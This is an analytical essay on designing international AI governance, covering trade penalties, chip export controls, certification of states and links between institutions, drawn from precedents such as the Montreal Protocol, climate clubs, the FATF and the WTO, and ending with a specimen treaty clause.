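In the example this is 4.5 + 1.25 = 5.75, so six other states must already be inside before another will join. Harsher restrictions reduce only the second term, so about half the other states must already be inside however large t is, because a new member loses its trade with everyone still outside. A deeper treaty raises the threshold. If following the rules cost 20 instead of 5, the formula would give 9.5, and no state would join even if the other nine had.

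A minimum participation rule helps states get past the threshold. If the duties and the trade ban begin only once seven states have ratified, the first six risk nothing. The seventh still takes a risk, because its payoff is −5 if the last three stay out and +4 if they follow.

Real states differ in size, so the threshold depends more on which markets belong than on how many. A ban by the EU, the United States and China would hurt most exporters more than a ban by a hundred small economies.

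### The Montreal Protocol

Scott Barrett's *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (1997) showed that a credible threat to ban trade with non-members could sustain full cooperation. In his model, as in the example, members do not have to carry out the threat once everyone has joined. They would be willing to carry it out only if enough countries took part, so Barrett stressed a minimum level of participation.

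The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, fits this account well. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and aerosols. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's limits.

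The OECD called this use of trade restrictions novel and counted 163 ratifications by 1997. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credited the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992 as the product ban approached. But members had agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs of switching chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Because the funding and the trade threat came at the same time, it is impossible to tell from the ratification dates how much each contributed. Barrett's account also shows that the richest members had reason to act anyway.

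The protocol told members to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they concluded that such a ban was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell from the finished product whether a factory had used the chemicals to make it.

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested whether a similar threat could work for climate change. Each member of his club would price carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed minimum per tonne and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His model divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join under 44 combinations of minimum price and tariff.

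In one example, all the other rich countries have joined, the carbon price is $25 and the tariff is 4 percent. The table shows the effects on the United States in billions of dollars a year.

| Effect | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | +35.5 | −8.6 |

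Without tariffs, the United States would lose 8.2 by joining, but with them it would gain 44.1. Most of the difference comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders. The tariffs it would avoid account for only 15.6, and counting those alone, its gain from joining would be 7.4. Income from taxing outsiders also disappears as they join, so a large country might prefer a club that leaves some countries outside to one that includes them all.

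Participation depended on how the tariff compared with the carbon price:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff | Regions in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 |
| $12.50 or $25 | 2% or more | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | Unstable, about 3 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 |
| $100 | 9% | Unstable, about 4 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

A low tariff can sustain a treaty only if the treaty requires little of its members. At a target carbon price of $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join, which left the club so small that the penalty for staying out was also small. For some tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average world carbon price than a $50 target, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price and the cost of staying out does not. An AI agreement that required only incident reports might need a small trade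 penalty, but one that stopped frontier training might need a penalty larger than its members could bear to impose.

Nordhaus made the large assumptions that the treaty would change international trade law to permit the tariffs and that it would forbid retaliation, and he warned of serious dangers to the trading system. Barrett (2008) was more doubtful, arguing in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy. No government has yet tried a club of this kind, so Nordhaus's results show only what the incentives would be under his assumptions.

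### Lists and ratings of whole countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has long penalised countries for weak rules. It has about 40 members but reviews countries worldwide. Its reviewers check whether a country has the right laws and use 11 defined outcomes to judge whether those laws work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" if they have agreed to a plan to fix them, and the worst cases go on a "black list".

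The FATF asks members to take special measures against some blacklisted countries. Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks, which may ask more questions, charge more or avoid those countries. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws against terrorist financing.

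Both results need some caution. The FATF lists a country because reviewers have found problems, and investors may already have been leaving because of them. Countries also promise reforms when they enter the grey list, so some of the new laws might have followed without any financial pressure. Even so, the FATF shows that a small group can influence many outsiders if it controls something as valuable as access to major banks.

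Aviation regulators also judge whole countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits states. The US Federal Aviation Administration then assesses for itself whether a country's regulator meets those standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the top rating in 2023. Because the restriction applied to every Mexican airline, even well-run ones had a reason to press their government for reform.

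ICAO combines this pressure with help. After it found a serious safety concern in its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Almost every state already belongs to ICAO, so the ratings are evidence about how to get states to meet standards, not how to get them to join.

### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for applying these methods to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies, that have adequate rules on civilian AI and enforce them. The plan would work in four steps.

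1. **States agree on minimum standards.** One version would require each state to license three things: training runs above a set amount of computation, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The suggested limit for training runs is 10²⁴ operations.
2. **National regulators apply the standards.** They inspect their own companies, so a frontier state need not show its companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. A state without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it.
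3. **The IAIO audits each state.** As in FATF reviews, a state would have to show that its regulator gets results.
4. **Certified states restrict trade with the rest.** They would bar products if any AI used in developing them came from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to such states.

A state would need certification to receive advanced chips, but exporters could still refuse to supply it on other grounds. A state that expected the United States to deny it chips anyway would therefore have less incentive to seek certification.

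Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a state must impose both trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. In the ten-state example, each of the seven members loses 6 by not trading with the three outsiders. Each would rather keep trading with them and leave enforcement to the other members, but if all seven did so, the outsiders would have no reason to join. Under the stronger version, a member that kept trading with outsiders would lose its trade with the six other members, which is worth 12. Enforcement therefore continues by default, unlike ordinary sanctions, which lapse unless members agree to keep them going.

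The same rule makes the arrangement fragile if an important member leaves. The remaining members would have to stop trading with it, and some might prefer to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade of exits. In the example, a full treaty survives the loss of three states but not of four at once, so the exit of a single member with a market as large as four of those states could cause the treaty to collapse. Founding states would also need more political will to adopt the stronger version.

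Trager and colleagues support their approach with a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Many of the successful treaties were themselves about trade or finance, so the finding may not apply to a safety treaty enforced through trade penalties.

An import ban would hurt countries that sell AI products abroad or use uncertified AI in their export industries, while a chip ban would hurt those that want to build data centres. A poor state with no such exports and no plans for data centres could ignore both bans for now. That matters little for safety until the state becomes a convenient place for foreign developers to avoid regulation.

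### Denying chips to outsiders

Other proposals rely on chips alone. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders. Benefit-sharing would compensate members for the burden of the rules, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced hardware and software. He leaves open whether non-democracies could join.

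*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would work alongside a separate inspection agency. The most demanding plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI far more capable than people.

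| Proposal | Likely founders | What a state must accept | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A group of like-minded states | Licensing and effective national regulation | Markets for AI products and, optionally, chips and models |
| O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing and export controls | Chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models |
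| Secure Chips Agreement | Participating chip exporters | An international agency's safeguards | Large quantities of the most advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | A halt to large training runs and to some research | Chips and chipmaking equipment, with sanctions and other action if needed |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. Scher's group would also require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips (Nvidia's leading model of 2022), or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The group expects a coalition of the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and pressure.

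That expectation is plausible for most small states, since the two countries produce more than 40% of the world's economic output and most frontier AI. But the treaty requires so much of its members that other states with serious AI ambitions might stay out, as regions did in Nordhaus's $100 club. Trade measures also could not bring in the two founders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to the treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

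In January 2025, without any treaty, the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups by their access to US chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a few close allies faced almost no restrictions. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took full effect. A country in the middle group could not have relied on either policy when deciding whether to change its own laws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a shared list of restricted countries, with licences issued by an international authority, but notes that it would be hard to stop a member from abandoning the arrangement later.

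### Tracing AI and chips

An import ban requires customs officers to know which products involve uncertified AI. A car may contain no AI even though its engineers used a model to design the brakes. The Montreal Protocol's members failed to solve this problem in 1993, and it is harder for AI because a model leaves no chemical residue and can cross a border as a file. Companies could keep records of the models they use, as timber companies record where their wood comes from. But a supplier could lie about which model wrote its software, and an inspector would often have no way to check.

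A narrower ban would be easier to enforce. Certified states could block online AI services run from uncertified states and forbid their own companies to buy models from developers there. This would affect the companies that governments most want to regulate without restricting trade in ordinary goods. It would not stop people from downloading open-weight models.

Exporters have trouble tracking chips after selling them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), American export controls assume that exporters can check who uses a chip, detect resale through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips, but the controls themselves cannot ensure any of this. A registry of chip owners and locations would help with resale, but renting is a different problem because the chip never enters the restricted country.

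ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, put the foreign cloud computing available to China in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A chip ban that exempted cloud services would therefore give outsiders much less reason to join, and might even encourage them to rent from members instead of accepting the members' rules.

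### Could China supply the outsiders?

If China stayed outside a chip agreement, other outsiders could try to buy from Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, but for now Huawei has few to spare. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so its output would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia would produce. The main bottleneck in Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, which export controls make hard for it to obtain. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

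Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI sites, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

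China's own companies also want more chips than Huawei can make. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips outside China. A state that stayed outside could not expect to get frontier-scale computing from China soon.

Most outsiders want far less than that. One percent of Huawei's 2026 output would be about 8,800 H100-equivalents, several times the size at which Trager and colleagues would require a data centre to have a licence. China could spare that much for a few states whose support it valued. Denying chips therefore gives the American side more leverage over countries with large ambitions, such as the Gulf states, than over a country that needs one modest national data centre.

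Denying chips to China would also fail to keep it below a fixed limit on training. If Horinger could run as a single cluster at a fifth of its theoretical speed, it would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. Denying chips can keep a large outsider behind the frontier, but it cannot make that outsider stop training. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, China would be a founder, which would leave other states without a major alternative supplier of chips.

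The leverage also depends on what exporters choose to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would leave the members of a chip agreement with much less to withhold.

### Who would retaliate?

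A state shut out of large markets can do little about it unless it is large enough to retaliate. In 2012 the EU began charging foreign airlines for their emissions on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to comply, Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to keep American airlines out of the scheme. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents before the year ended.

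Chip controls have met a stronger response. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, both governments suspended the new rules for a year. A member of a chip agreement would have to consider whether it could cope without the target state's exports.

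In Nordhaus's example, retaliation could wipe out the $36.7 billion a year that the United States gains from tariffs on outsiders. Trade restrictions are so most likely to work on small states that depend on the members' markets and supply nothing the members need. Against a frontier power, they are more likely to start a trade war than to work.

### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's rules on goods limit such measures in three ways. A member must treat the same product equally well whichever member it comes from, must treat imports no worse than domestic goods once they have entered, and generally may not ban imports or exports. A ban on AI products from uncertified states would probably break the first and third rules, and a chip export ban would break the third. Services such as hosted AI models fall under separate rules, which depend more on which markets each country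 has promised to open.

The WTO's general exceptions allow measures for aims such as protecting human life or conserving natural resources, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions or serve as disguised protectionism. The United States, for example, banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets designed to spare sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how it was applied, because the United States had demanded essentially its own rules from everyone and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. The judges upheld a revised measure in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept other programmes that were equally effective.

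For AI, this favours certification over a membership test. A ban has a better chance if any state can qualify, if states may meet the standard in different ways, and if a refused state gets reasons and a chance to respond. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that followed its limits had the same merit. But such an exemption reduces the incentive to join, since a state can keep its trade by complying without joining. A designer who mainly wants safe behaviour should accept that trade-off.

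The security exception is broader. It lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods for military use and an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state may judge for itself whether the exception applies. But in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods, a WTO panel ruled that judges may check whether an emergency exists. Another panel rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs in 2022. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, so the ruling has had no binding effect.

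Export controls on advanced chips fit the security exception better than a ban on cars designed with foreign AI would. A government can currently avoid a final ruling on either measure. The more immediate constraint is the risk that other governments will retaliate if they consider the measure unfair.

The EU's carbon border charge shows how far careful design can help. Since January 2026, importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen have owed roughly what EU producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge depends on the emissions from making a product, not on whether its country of origin has signed any agreement. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly because of the charge. But Russia filed a WTO complaint against it that year, India has objected repeatedly, and the United States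 obtained a promise of extra flexibility as part of a trade deal.

A trade measure based on AI risk would be harder to defend than one based on carbon emissions. Officials can estimate the emissions from a tonne of steel, and the EU uses default figures when a producer supplies none. They have no comparable way to estimate how much danger a model adds when it is used somewhere in a supply chain. Certifying whole countries avoids that calculation, but it shuts out careful developers whose governments regulate badly, which makes a claim of unfair discrimination easier to bring.

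## Making membership of one institution depend on another

Other countries may require a state to hold a certificate from one institution before trading with that state. If a second institution also requires the certificate for entry, states must join the first institution before they can join the second. Designers have to choose whether to link the two institutions and, if so, how tightly.

### Four ways to arrange benefits and rules

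A group of governments that wants both shared hosted compute and safety rules can choose from four basic arrangements. Each leaves an outside state with different options.

| Arrangement | What a state may choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One body for both | Both or neither | The World Trade Organization |
| Separate bodies, with the rules as a prerequisite for the benefits | Neither, the rules alone, or both | The EU's GSP+ tariff scheme |
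| Informal side deal | Whatever two governments agree | The EU and Russia in 2004 |
| No link | Any combination | Most AI bodies in 2026 |

Making membership of the safety body a prerequisite for joining the benefits body lets a state accept the rules without the benefits, which a single body does not allow. State X from the earlier example would never do this, because it would lose 3 and gain nothing, but a frontier developer might. China, for example, needs American cloud computing less than most countries do, but it could want a treaty that limited American training runs along with its own. With separate bodies, it could accept the safety rules without joining an American-led benefits body. If states had to join the benefits body first, that requirement could keep China out of the safety body, where its membership matters most.

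The best arguments for a single body concern power and cost. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares centralised with fragmented governance using the history of other regimes. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental governance is more scattered, and its parts have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase those down until 2016. An AI benefits body could make the same kind of mistake by paying for data centres that a safety body was trying to limit. A single body also spares poorer states from sending the same few specialists to several sets of meetings.

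But a single body can take years to set up. Cihon and colleagues note that in 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the Uruguay Round, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 percent, though they were also negotiating much else. If a single body fails, its members lose both its benefits and its rules. A single body will also probably have to either restrict its membership to keep strict rules or relax its rules to gain members. Cihon and colleagues reached no general verdict because so much depends on the design, but they thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

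A prerequisite keeps much of the leverage a single body would have and puts less at risk. If members of the safety body fell out over inspections, the compute body could go on serving states that already had certificates. Governments can also add a prerequisite to institutions that already exist. The drawback is that the members of both bodies have to agree on what the prerequisite means, and either body can loosen it.

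An informal side deal is the quickest arrangement and the easiest to tailor to one important state. The superpowers used such deals with countries that wanted more than the NPT offered everyone. Leaders can also deny making a trade, which helps if voters would resent it, but the vagueness that allows this also makes the deal hard to enforce.

Leaving the institutions unlinked can attract states that would not accept them as a package. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected several overlapping AI institutions to emerge and saw advantages in that. Governments can choose different partners for each task, and can start with non-binding agreements where a treaty is out of reach. A state willing to join a testing network might stay away if membership also committed it to inspections. Cihon and colleagues cite a climate example,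 the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership, which secured voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. The drawbacks are duplication, gaps and forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever institution suits it best.

In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* (2012), Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen model the choice between integrating regimes and keeping them separate as depending on spillovers, the effects that cooperation on one issue has on another. Governments have reason to integrate two issues when progress on one sets back the other, as with hydrofluorocarbons, because separate negotiators would keep undoing each other's work. If progress on one issue helps the other, governments can leave the regimes separate and avoid bargaining over both at once.

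For AI, this theory suggests linking some benefits and not others. Sharing compute makes it easier to train dangerous models, so the people who allocate it need to work with the people who set the safety rules. Training a country's officials to evaluate models helps safety whether or not the country has signed an agreement, so requiring a signature first would mostly reduce the number of trained officials. But the theory leaves out the motive behind tactical linkage, which is to win a concession on an unrelated issue.

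### How the WTO became a package

The Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, is the largest example of that motive. Until then, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) could decline many of its side agreements and keep their basic trading rights. The most important of these rights was most-favoured-nation treatment, which entitled each member to the best tariff rates that any other member offered. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, nearly all the agreements, including one on intellectual property known as TRIPS, bind every member. A few optional agreements, called plurilaterals, bind only the states that accept them.

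Developed countries brought intellectual property into the trade talks through forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues report that these countries steered it away from the UN's trade and development conference, first towards the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and then into the GATT. WIPO had treaties on the subject but could not withhold access to markets. According to the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), developing countries resisted until they faced losing concessions on farm goods and textiles, which were crucial to their economies.

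By October 1990, American and European negotiators were circulating papers on a "single undertaking" that would combine all the accords, the trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reported. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes how they made it so hard for other countries to refuse. In 1991 the two sides agreed on what they privately called "the power play". They would withdraw from the 1947 GATT and sign a new, legally separate GATT with the same substance. Their old promises of most-favoured-nation treatment would lapse, and only countries that accepted the whole WTO package would get new ones.

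Suppose a country gains 10 from selling to the United States and Europe under the old GATT. Under the new package, it would gain another 2 from farm and textile concessions and lose 4 from intellectual property rules, for a total of 8. If it could keep the old agreement, it would refuse the package. Once the United States and Europe leave that agreement, refusing would leave it with 0, so the country joins and ends up 2 worse off than before the round began.

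Nearly every GATT member joined, but in a case like this even full membership would not show that members had gained. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) found that governments opened trade rounds by bargaining under the rules but closed them by using their power, with results that could leave some countries worse off. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries and has a side in this argument. But Steinberg, who once worked as a lawyer for the US trade representative, agrees with it on the main point, that the two largest markets dictated the outcome.

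The power play probably cannot work again in trade. The United States and the EU have since signed many bilateral and regional trade agreements that contain most-favoured-nation promises. A partner in one of these would keep its access even if both powers left the WTO. Developing countries also learned to combine issues. In the Uruguay Round, a richer country could break up a coalition they had formed on a single issue by offering one member a better deal. In the next round, which began at Doha in 2001, they took common positions on many issues at once, so each had something to lose by defecting. This let them block other countries' terms, though not impose their own.

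Packaging agreements together makes it easier for a state to block one it does not object to in order to win something on another. Even the WTO's optional agreements can be blocked this way, because adding a new one requires consensus. In 2024 India and a few others blocked an investment agreement that more than 120 members wanted to add, although it would not have bound the countries that stayed out.

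An American-led AI coalition could withdraw the chip access that most countries now have and restore it only to those that accepted safety rules. Each bilateral chip deal makes that harder, because a country with guaranteed supplies, like a country with its own trade agreement, can refuse the rules and keep what it has. A government that expects to want this option later should therefore put a clause in today's bilateral deals that lets it add safety conditions.

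### GSP+ and ratification on paper

The EU's GSP+ scheme ties a benefit from one institution to the rules of others. It removes tariffs on many goods from vulnerable developing countries that have ratified a list of treaties on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. The law that expires at the end of 2026 lists 27 treaties. Most are UN or International Labour Organization treaties, and the EU did not need either body's consent to make ratification a condition of its tariff cuts.

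The condition has led to ratifications. El Salvador had long refused to ratify two core labour conventions on trade unions, but it ratified them in 2006, when it had to do so to keep its trade preferences. The following year its supreme court ruled that part of one convention conflicted with the constitution. The EU opened an investigation, and El Salvador amended its constitution in 2009. If the EU had checked only whether El Salvador had ratified the conventions, the ratification might have had no practical effect.

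Pakistan has been harder to influence. It ratified the UN's main treaties on civil and political rights and on torture in 2010 and entered GSP+ in 2014. A decade later it was exporting €7.5 billion of goods a year under the scheme and saving about €732 million in tariffs, according to IANS's *Pakistan faces fresh EU scrutiny over GSP+ trade benefits* (2026). That is nearly 10 percent of the goods' value, a large advantage for a textile exporter. Yet Pakistan Today's *EU flags Pakistan GSP+ compliance shortcomings* (2026) reported that the European Commission had found some progress on legislation but also gaps that Pakistan must close to stay eligible. The concerns include enforced disappearances, extrajudicial killings and the independence of judges.

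An official can confirm in a day that a country has ratified a treaty, but may need years to judge whether the country is complying with it. By then an export industry may depend on the EU's trade preferences, and withdrawing them would hurt textile workers who had nothing to do with the violations. The EU has seldom done so. Sri Lanka lost its preferences in 2010 over human rights and regained them in 2017.

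The scheme's replacement should make it easier for the EU to withdraw preferences. It starts on 1 January 2027 and will cover 65 developing countries for ten years, according to the European Commission's *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026). The new law lengthens the list of treaties, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trade* describes a faster procedure for suspending preferences after serious violations. Countries already in GSP+ keep their preferences until the end of 2028, but IANS's *Pakistan faces tougher scrutiny as EU reviews future GSP+ access* (2026) reports that renewal will not be automatic. Pakistan will therefore lose its preferences unless it qualifies again, whereas under the old arrangement the EU had to decide to withdraw them as a punishment.

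An AI prerequisite would face the same gap between law and practice. A country could pass a law on licensing AI models in a few months and give the regulator two employees. If passing the law were enough to gain access to shared compute, the country would have little reason to hire more.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

In 2004 the EU appears to have traded support for Russia's entry to the WTO for Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The protocol could take effect only once industrialised countries accounting for 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The countries that had ratified by 2004 accounted for 44 percent. The United States, with 36 percent, had rejected the protocol in 2001, so it could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent.

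On 21 May 2004, the EU and Russia concluded their bilateral talks on Russia's WTO membership. That day, with EU leaders beside him, President Vladimir Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO, that this would improve Russia's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol, and that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia's parliament approved the protocol in October, and it took effect in February 2005. The two sides published no agreement that made one step a condition of the other, so the evidence for an exchange is the timing and Putin's remarks, though this is more evidence than most side deals leave.

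It is less clear that the exchange changed the outcome. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 as Soviet industry collapsed, so it was far below its Kyoto limit and could hope to sell its spare allowances. It gave up little by ratifying, and might have ratified anyway once it had won what concessions it could by delaying. The EU also conceded little. It had wanted Russia to stop selling gas to Russian industry at far below the export price, but settled for gradual price increases.

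Russia also got only the EU's consent to its WTO membership. Other members had their own demands, so Russia did not join until August 2012. A provider that promises to help a state join an institution the provider does not control should expect the state to discount the promise heavily. Russia had the advantage of controlling its own ratification, so it could wait until it had seen what the EU would sign.

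Kyoto's minimum participation rule protected the first countries to ratify, but it also let Russia block the treaty while it bargained for concessions. An AI agreement that took effect only after the United States and China had both ratified it would give each of them the same power. If access to shared compute depended on that agreement, a delay in the US Senate would also delay access to the compute.

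### Political alignment and entry

A prerequisite works as an incentive only if a state that meets it gets in. WTO members have wide discretion over admission. A new member joins "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", and two-thirds of the members must approve those terms. The WTO's founding agreement doesn't list reforms that would guarantee entry, so existing members can ask a great deal of one applicant and little of another.

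*Joining the Club* (2017), by Christina Davis and Meredith Wilf, examines which countries applied to the GATT and the WTO and how quickly they got in. It finds that democracies, and countries whose foreign policy resembled that of existing members, were more likely to join. This counts against the usual view that countries first open their economies and then join. The GATT admitted Poland in 1967 and Romania in 1971, although tariffs meant little in their planned economies. Western governments hoped to loosen both countries' ties to Moscow. GATT members turned down the Soviet Union when it asked to take part in the Uruguay Round in 1986.

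In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Davis extended the argument to other international organisations. She argues that governments use membership to favour their friends and keep out their rivals, and that vague entry rules let them do it. The OECD is one of her main cases. It invites countries to apply and looks for "like-mindedness", which can refer to economic or foreign policy.

This evidence cannot fully separate politics from economics. Countries that vote together at the UN also tend to trade with each other and have similar laws, and a government that hopes to join a body may start voting with its members beforehand. Still, the Soviet and Polish cases are hard to explain by trade policy alone. For AI, the finding means that a government on poor terms with the United States might doubt that it would ever receive American compute, however good its safety laws. If it expects a refusal,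 the prerequisite gives it no reason to adopt those laws.

A government may also join a body it has little economic use for because an ally asked it to, as some of Pax Silica's smaller signatories may have done. But this brings in the founders' allies, whom they could often have persuaded without an institution.

### Existing and proposed prerequisites for AI

From its launch in 2020, the Global Partnership on AI required states to endorse the OECD's AI principles to join. The Carnegie Endowment thought this requirement had limited the partnership's growth. The content of the principles probably did not keep out China, the largest absentee. China had already accepted much of the text in 2019, when it and the other G20 members adopted AI principles drawn directly from the OECD's. But it was not going to join a partnership that Canada and France had started for countries with shared democratic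 values.

In July 2024, the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI. The combined body had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The original partnership had 28 countries and the EU, so the merger increased the number of member countries by more than half. All 16 new countries came in because they already belonged to the OECD.

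The merger requires little of members beyond support for the non-binding principles, and the six countries outside the OECD take part on an equal footing. One secretariat can now do work that two were duplicating. But the merger also ties the partnership more closely to an organisation with selective membership, which is reasonable for a research forum but would be a disadvantage for a body that needed China to exercise restraint.

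Proposals to put safety conditions on access to compute or models would demand much more of countries. The Carnegie Endowment outlines a version based on the NPT, in which countries receiving AI technology, compute or finance would have to meet safety standards and give up certain kinds of development and use. It contrasts this with global health funds such as Gavi, which leave countries more freedom, and expects AI to end up somewhere between the two. A programme in Africa already looks like a compromise. Britain and its partners committed $100 million to AI skills and computing power there, and the programme also aims to help governments write sound AI rules, but it does not require those rules before providing support.

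The Carnegie Endowment worries mainly that strict Western conditions would send countries to China. It argues that nuclear conditions held because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of weapons, leaving buyers no other supplier. This somewhat oversimplifies the history, since Western exporters undercut each other's conditions for years, but the concern about AI is sound because China is unlikely to turn away a country for failing an American safety test. A safety condition is most likely to work when attached to large amounts of advanced compute, which China cannot yet spare, and is unlikely to work when attached to small models or basic training.

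Making access to compute conditional on membership also gives the United States and China no incentive to join, because they have their own data centres. A prerequisite can influence a frontier state only if the state wants something other than compute from the other institution, such as the right to lead it or to sell through it.

### A specimen clause

Suppose that one body shares hosted compute and a separate Safety Agreement sets rules and carries out inspections. The compute body's charter might link the two as follows:

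1. A state may use the shared compute only while it holds a certificate under the Safety Agreement. A state that supplies the compute must hold one too.
2. The Safety Agreement's technical panel shall certify a state if its licensing law is in force, its regulator has the staff and powers to apply the law, and inspectors have had the access they requested. The panel shall consider nothing else.
3. A state that has ratified the Safety Agreement and filed a plan to carry it out shall receive a quarter of its full allocation for up to eighteen months. It may use this provision once.
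4. A full certificate lasts three years. A state that wants to keep its access must qualify again.
5. States already using the compute when this clause takes effect have two years to obtain a certificate.
6. A state that meets the core duties listed in the annex, but not the others, shall receive half its allocation.
7. A state may appeal to three arbitrators, who shall rule within ninety days. Its access continues in the meantime unless the panel finds an immediate danger.
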